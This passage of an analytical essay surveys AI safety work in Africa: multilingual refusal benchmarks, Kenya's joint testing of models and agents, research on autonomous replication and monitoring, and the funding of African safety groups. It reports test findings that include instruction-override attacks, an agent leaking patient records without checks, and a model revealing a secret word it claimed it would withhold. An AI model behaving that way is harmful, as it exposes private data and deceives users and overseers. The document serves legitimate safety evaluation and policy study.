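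| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The safety gap between English and African languages has almost closed for the best commercial model, but it remains wide for the small open models that researchers with little money can run on their own machines. These scores come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be biased towards the top-ranked model because OpenAI made both, although people checked a sample.

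Azime and colleagues also trained a small guard model that performs about as well as models up to 30 times its size, so a clinic or a start-up could run it cheaply. When they trained a small chatbot, Tiny Aya Earth, on their examples, its score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones rose from 75.5 to 86.8 in the African languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) proposes a way to restore refusals without retraining a model.

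The Lacuna Fund and Google's charitable arm funded AfriGuard. AfriGuard describes itself as safety research, and most of the situations it set out to cover, such as ethnic tension and poor access to health care, are present harms. Community conflict is the exception, because incitement in a local language could contribute to mass killing.

### Kenya and the joint tests

Governments have run similar tests through an international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya joined at the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, as the only African member, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, and the UK AI Security Institute (2026) still lists no other African country. The members have since renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which now coordinates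 it, said the new name reflects the network's changing priorities. Kenya still uses the term "AI safety". In September 2026, Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Philip Thigo, the country's technology envoy, saw growing momentum for talks on AI safety.

Kenya's main contribution to the network's testing has been Kiswahili. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), institutes from nine members gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, harmful and harmless requests in ten languages. The tests covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. People judged whether each answer was acceptable.

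Most languages came within 10 to 15% of the English results. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on one kind of harm, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. The Kenyan testers saw models mix Kiswahili with English, or give some of the steps for an illegal act before declining to help. One model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it anyway. Attempts to override instructions caused the most trouble. At least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Kiswahili, but the same was true in Japanese and Korean, so having plenty of text in a language does not guarantee good safeguards.

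The later *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to frontier concerns because it tested agents, AI systems that take actions instead of only answering questions. It gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools for jobs such as sending email and moving money. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction, or a careless agent might expose private information. Kenya contributed ten of the tasks, all about fraud, and the tools for them.

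The agents passed 35% of the Kiswahili tasks, compared with about 40% in English. That gap is roughly 15 attempts out of 312, and the testers ran each task only once, so it could be chance. The gap between the models was much larger, with one passing 51% of the Kiswahili tasks and the other 20%. An agent could also fail an innocent task through incompetence, so these rates don't measure only danger. The plainly criminal tasks are easier to interpret because only a refusal counted as a pass, and the agents refused 23% of them in Kiswahili. Even the better model handed over patient records to someone who said they were for research, without checking who was asking.

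The network's members described both exercises as safety testing. Kenya worked on fraud and leaks of private information, which are present harms. Britain led a separate set of tests on cyberattacks, which could cause severe harm. Michael Michie and Stephanie Kasaon contributed to both exercises and helped Ireri and colleagues write their paper on severe risk. Kenya's technical role therefore depends partly on the small group that has published much of the African work on the subject.

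### Biological misuse and autonomous agents

A few people in Africa have worked directly on dangers central to the narrow safety agenda. One is Darlington Akogo, who runs mino Health AI Labs, a health technology company in Ghana. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), the company's work showed that people could use an AI system trained on biological data to design new and highly toxic agents. The Global Center concluded that even well-intentioned developers must look for such uses themselves, because reacting after an attack would be too late.

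This warning about severe risk comes from a company that builds medical tools, not a group formed to study catastrophe. It is weaker evidence than a published test, since the Global Center reported no measurements, and designing a substance on a computer is easier than making it. The organisers called the subject AI safety, in the broad sense.

In South Africa, Jaco Du Toit has worked on the danger of agents that escape human control. At a Cape Town meeting listed in AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks*, he spoke about cheaper ways to test agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to copy themselves, obtain money or computing power and overcome obstacles without human help. Full tests are expensive, so researchers look for simpler tasks that predict how an agent would do on the full tests. According to Ireri and colleagues, OpenAI counts this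 ability among the possible severe dangers it is still researching.

Du Toit's subject is not specific to Africa, and only 15 people attended the meeting. The talk shows that at least one person in South Africa works on loss of control, but it does not show that the wider machine learning community has taken up the subject.

### Whether refusals say anything about loss of control

Someone who worries mainly about extinction could reply that almost all of this research measures the risk of misuse rather than loss of control. How often a model refuses harmful requests in Hausa does not show whether it pursues aims of its own.

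That is correct, and it limits what these benchmarks can show. But severe harm does not require loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists weak safeguards in less common languages among the gaps that people could exploit to cause chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber harm. A malicious user anywhere could exploit this gap by switching languages. The Forum, which represents companies that build frontier AI, cites the joint test in which Kenya took part.

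African-language tests also matter for supervising agents. Developers who fear losing control of an agent often plan to have another model monitor it, and that model has to understand what it reads. In the network's agent exercise, AI judges' assessments differed from people's on about 40% of the Kiswahili results. A bank in Nairobi could not rely on such judges to supervise an agent that handles payments in Kiswahili, whether the agent was misaligned, badly designed or following a thief's instructions.

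A weaker argument is that if a model refuses harmful requests in English but not in Zulu, its developers taught it something narrower than they intended, and they might have made the same mistake when teaching it to accept correction. Ireri and colleagues expect African conditions to expose general faults of this kind. For now this is only an analogy, because none of the African benchmarks measures whether a model resists being switched off or deceives its supervisors. Researchers could check by translating existing tests of those behaviours into Hausa or Kiswahili and comparing the results with English.

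## Organisations, training and money behind AI safety in Africa

Several people who have written about severe AI risk in Africa also work for small organisations that promote AI safety there. Nearly all of the money for these organisations comes from North America and Europe, so they may exist because African researchers want them or because Northern donors do. Local interest is the likelier explanation when people started work before anyone paid them, or carried on after donors turned them down.

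### From a student society to a fellowship in Cape Town

Effective Altruism UCT (2021), the student society that later ran a safety workshop at IndabaX South Africa, announced an online panel on AI alignment more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The organisers planned to base the first half on *Human Compatible*, a book by the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, and to ask how best to reduce existential risk. The second half would focus on Africa, including whether powerful AI in the hands of rich countries would "simply lead to greater exploitation of Africa".

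The movement and the book came from the North, but the students raised a concern that critics of the safety agenda share. The students also found speakers with ties to the Indaba. Pelonomi Moiloa, a data scientist, had spoken about ethics and bias at IndabaX in 2019, and Arnu Pretorius worked at InstaDeep, which later helped fund the Indaba.

People from these student events now help run AI Safety South Africa, which offers courses and research programmes. Benjamin Sturgeon, who spoke at the IndabaX workshop, is its strategic director, and Claude Formanek, who co-moderated the 2021 panel, managed research for its fellowship. Another staff member, Imaan Khadir, also directs Effective Altruism South Africa.

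In 2025 AI Safety South Africa offered 12-week courses on alignment and governance, online and in four South African cities. Two of its courses had more than 100 participants each, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the group's own funding request on Manifund, a website where donors back proposed projects.

The fellowship in early 2026 covered cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. Ten fellows spent three months in Cape Town, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. They came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. At the closing event, one fellow presented a test of whether AI agents can tell when sharing private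 information is appropriate. Others had built a tool for studying whether agents can represent people's views faithfully in a debate.

These projects could have taken place anywhere. The organisers promoted Cape Town partly as a cheaper alternative to British and American research centres, and as an option for researchers who face strict visa rules. The fellowship brought safety research to Africa, but it doesn't show as clearly that African researchers chose the subject.

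Enrolment in the 12-week courses is probably better evidence of interest in AI safety than the more than 1,000 fellowship applications, since course participants had less to gain. The fellowship's organisers budgeted $20,500 for each fellow, including a stipend of about $9,400 (46%) for three months. They also paid for accommodation and offered introductions to leading laboratories. Many young researchers would apply for such a post whatever its subject, and the applicants came from around the world, not only from Africa.

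Leo Hyams, who founded AI Safety South Africa, said the fellowship had produced "phenomenal outcomes". The organisation depends on donors, which gives its head a strong reason to praise the fellowship, so the fellows' later papers and jobs will be a better measure of its results.

Some researchers outside the safety organisations also took an interest. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University, which studies digital transformation and AI governance, co-hosted a workshop with AI Safety South Africa in March 2026 and presented its work there. Gray Manicom is studying the internal workings of models to learn how to adapt them to African settings. Willem Fourie and Isabel Ray proposed splitting the signal that developers use to train a model's behaviour into separate moral components, so that people can inspect and audit each one. Both projects use ideas from alignment research but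 do not address extinction.

### Research groups that widened their aims

The ILINA Program in Kenya has had closer ties to existential-risk donors. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended a grant to Cecil Abungu for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, open to undergraduates and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. Abungu coordinates ILINA, and the grant probably helped pay for its first programme, which ran in 2023. Elvis Cosmos, a lawyer and one of the first fellows, designed an introductory workshop on longtermism and the governance of outer space, according to *The Crew*, a staff page.

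Abungu has also studied traditional African thought about the long-term future, according to *Cecil Abungu*, a profile from CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk. Although this looks like Northern donors introducing a Northern philosophy, a donor may have found someone who already cared about the subject.

By its fifth fellowship, ILINA was giving African policy more prominence. The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists African AI policymaking first among seven subjects, and invites projects that would help officials govern AI in line with "AI safety objectives". In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, however, ILINA asked donors for $12,000 stipends and said the money would help talented Africans learn about existential risk from AI and then work on it. The descriptions may differ only because one was written for applicants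 and the other for donors. A donor who worries about extinction and a Kenyan law graduate who wants to advise a ministry could support the same fellowship for different reasons.

Jonas Kgomo founded the Equiano Institute in 2023 as an alignment laboratory and asked for $120,000. One potential donor, Anton Makiievskyi, doubted that a laboratory in Africa was the most efficient way to find people who could help prevent AI from killing everyone, and suggested scholarships or targeted outreach instead. Kgomo replied in Manifund's *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa* that grassroots research had already worked for Masakhane and the Indaba. He also reported five research projects within a month of starting, but most of the researchers came from institutions such as Meta, MIT and Harvard, so the projects are weak evidence of demand in Africa.

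Equiano raised only $2,450 but continued operating. In a later update on Manifund, Kgomo called it a "responsible AI research lab" and said that volunteers were doing all of its research. By then it had run a fellowship on governance and alignment, trained United Nations diplomats and started work on tests that account for differences between languages and cultures. The Pulitzer Center's page *Jonas Kgomo* now describes the institute as an organisation that researches AI and technological development.

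Equiano continued after donors declined to fund it, which suggests that Kgomo and the volunteers had their own reasons for the work. But they wrote less about alignment as they moved further from donors' priorities, so their persistence is better evidence of interest in AI and Africa than of concern about extinction.

AI Safety South Africa has also adapted its programme, asking participants in its *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* in Johannesburg to work on the harms most likely to occur where Africans use AI.

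### Groups with little or no money

Volunteers have started other groups without waiting for a grant. AI Safety East Africa taught 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished the course. Kyalo then asked donors for $5,000 in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* to cover running costs and finish the learners' projects, but had received no pledges with a month left.

The table lists the publicly known amounts that donors had given or promised to the groups discussed so far. The amounts come from different years.

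| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil Abungu | Open Philanthropy | $294,000 | Fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism |
| AI Safety South Africa | UK AI Security Institute | $134,000 | Research on safety evaluation |
| AI Safety South Africa | Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | General support |
| Cooperative AI fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000 (pledged) | Fellows and running costs |
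| Cooperative AI fellowship | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | Fellows and running costs |
| Equiano Institute | Individual donors | $2,450 | Alignment laboratory |
| AI Safety East Africa | Individual donors | $0 by January 2026 | Running costs and learners' projects |

Abungu and AI Safety South Africa account for all but $2,450 of this money. People in Africa started groups with and without Northern support, but only the groups with that support could pay stipends or hire staff. Northern money has therefore had more influence on which groups grew than on which ones started.

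AI Safety Hub Nigeria uses local problems to introduce students to an international career in AI safety. It began in 2025, offers a free four-week online course and plans to set up student-led groups at several universities. Its *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety* uses loan decisions, medical advice and hiring software to explain why AI safety matters. The organisers then help students apply to programmes such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is run by a frontier AI company. They are also seeking philanthropic funding.

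Donors can influence a group before it starts work. The founders of a proposed Centre for African AI Risk and Governance planned to present it at an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026, to test the idea and find their first funders, according to Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance*. They also planned to consult African policymakers, but if the policymakers and donors disagree, only the donors can decide whether the centre has a budget.

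### The African Hub and its partners

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the clearest case of Northern funding for AI safety in Africa. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched it on 28 September 2025 with money from the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). Officials from both countries gave opening remarks (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The IDRC's representative described the Hub as one of 13 such laboratories in the AI for Development programme.

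These donors fund a different kind of safety from the one that interests Open Philanthropy. AI4D, the donors' programme, defines AI safety for the Hub as technical work to make systems reliable and prevent harm, and AI security as defence against deliberate attacks. One of the Hub's main projects so far is on AI-related harm to women and girls. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the team meets community organisations to categorise harms and keep a register of cases. A government could fund all of this as development aid without believing that AI threatens human survival.

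The Hub also plans to train people. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, along with red-teaming workshops and a curriculum for African policymakers. According to the initiative's *Impact & Outcomes*, the Hub's targets include producing at least six publications, training researchers from at least seven countries and influencing policy in at least two. By August 2026 the initiative had taken applications for a master's fellowship in mapping AI harms.

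At the launch, the Hub named the Deep Learning Indaba and Masakhane among its partners. A year later there is little public evidence of joint work. The Global Center's annual report does not mention a project between the Hub and either of them. The nearest examples are indirect:

- Jonathan Shock, who co-leads the Hub, spoke at the red-teaming workshop in Lagos, which resembles the workshops the Hub had planned. But the Deep Learning Indaba did not name the Hub as an organiser when it announced the session.
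- AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* lists the Hub and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a related grant-making body, as partners. The competition offered $10,000 in prizes for ways to monitor AI harms and evaluate systems in African conditions, but the Centre for AI Security and Access ran it.
- The Global Center and the Masakhane African Languages Hub both belong to a network of 15 organisations working on trustworthy AI, launched in February 2026.
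- Samuel Segun of the Global Center co-wrote the AfriGuard safety test with members of Masakhane, but other donors paid for it.

The partnerships named at the launch are not evidence that the Indaba or Masakhane has adopted the Hub's agenda. People from these communities do work together, though, and the Hub has two years left in its initial programme.

### How audiences respond

Anthonio Oladimeji, who works in Ibadan and helps run courses through AI Safety Nigeria, has found that Nigerian officials respond poorly to talk of existential risk. It strikes them as abstract, Western and somebody else's problem, and they respond much more readily to the fear that Nigeria will lose jobs and data to foreign companies and become an economic colony again.

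Oladimeji still teaches the narrower subject, in courses that cover alignment, failures of human oversight and catastrophic risk. Most participants are new to these ideas, and Oladimeji says they usually ask why nobody had introduced them earlier. They may respond differently from the officials because people who sign up for a course on AI safety are already curious about it.

The testimony about officials is more convincing than the testimony about students, since an organiser has little reason to invent a cool reception. An organiser who needs funding has good reason to emphasise eager students, and Oladimeji has also complained that there is almost no money for this work in Africa. The same caution applies to AI Safety Zambia, whose organiser wrote in *Building AI Safety Capacity in Zambia Through Community* that a meetup had reaffirmed the reasons for starting the group. Neither account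 includes a survey of participants or the number who stayed involved.

Zindi, a network of data scientists, ran a competition with support from GSMA, an association of mobile phone companies. Its 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make AI models fail in African languages and mixed-language conversations. Judges kept 4,216 of these, from 307 people, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Hundreds of people with technical skills were therefore willing to do safety testing, but they may have wanted to win or to practise rather than to make AI safer, and their work doesn't show what they think about the risk of extinction.

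Organisers have also heard direct disagreement. At a round table held by AI Safety South Africa and ILINA at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said Africans should redefine existential risk. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he dismissed the chance of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa and said the likelier dangers were to democracy and social harmony. He thought a few scientists should still study rogue models, and called that work important. He spoke of extinction only when discussing AI built without African knowledge and cultures, which he compared to the extinction of a civilisation.

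Thigo's example does not refute the main argument about extinction, because an AI system that escaped human control in California could kill people in Nairobi even with no button in Africa. His case is stronger as a claim about what an African government can usefully do, since Kenya has more control over its elections than over a foreign laboratory.

Shock kept to the priorities he had set out at the Hub's launch, and did not call the danger remote. He was especially worried that one person could now build an AI agent to run a whole disinformation campaign during an election.

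Thigo also suggested that most African governments have overlooked AI safety rather than rejected it. He said that some colleagues think AI simply means ChatGPT, and that safety is too low a priority for them to think about. Chinasa Okolo attributed young people's interest to the fact that many are underemployed and want to help build AI. She also thought safety could give African researchers new subjects to work on. A fellowship may attract these young people mainly as a way into research, whatever they think of the risk.

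### What the source of money can prove

Critics of the safety agenda also depend on Northern money. Abeba Birhane is a leading critic of Northern AI, and her AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Nigatu works, receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate, the Bestseller Foundation, the European Artificial Intelligence & Society Fund and part of the Omidyar Group. Luminate has also paid the Global Center on AI Governance, which helps to run Africa's main AI safety hub, for a report on technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa.

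African language research has similar sponsors. At the Lagos Indaba, the Masakhane African Languages Hub announced 26 winners of a grant programme it runs with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. The programme received more than 800 applications, 85% of them from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). These applications are stronger evidence of African demand than the 1,000 for the cooperative AI fellowship, which came from a global pool, although money attracted applicants in both cases.

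Northern funding does not show that safety researchers, Birhane or Masakhane are insincere, just as sponsorship does not show that the Indaba is. A donor can choose people who already agree with it, so a researcher may hold the same views before and after the grant. Even then, the funding makes the debate less balanced, because people with other views remain unpaid and have less time to write.

Ten cooperative AI fellows would need $205,000 at the budgeted cost. The Indaba's grants to all the IndabaX events of 2025, at about $2,000 each, totalled roughly $88,000. The fellowship covered three months of full-time research, so the fellowship and the events are not substitutes. But a donor interested in cooperative AI made one kind of career possible for ten people, while most IndabaX organisers had much less money to work with.

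A donor's closer involvement is a better reason for concern than a grant alone. The African safety agenda by Segun and colleagues has 25 authors, including Matthew Smith, who works at the IDRC, which funds the Global Center's main projects. The paper lists his employer, but readers should not treat it as independent of the IDRC. The Global Center has also done commissioned work for Google and Meta, whose products it might need to criticise.

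An organisation's independence from its donors has to be judged by what it does with their money. AI Safety South Africa and ILINA gave Thigo a platform to dismiss a scenario that worries many of their donors. Google Research lists the Lagos session on building AI agents without frontier models among the events it took part in, although Google sells such models. Both cases show that sponsors tolerate some disagreement, but not how much, because organisers may avoid proposals they expect a donor to refuse, and such proposals leave no record.

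At the New Delhi round table, Okolo argued that African governments need their own bodies to test AI, partly to avoid relying on lenders, foreign organisations or philanthropies whose solutions may not suit them. The same reasoning applies to the safety organisations. South Africa's science ministry helps fund the Global Center, but African public money is rare in this field. If the University of Cape Town keeps teaching AI safety after the British and Canadian grants end, that would be stronger evidence of local demand than anything the Hub has done so far.
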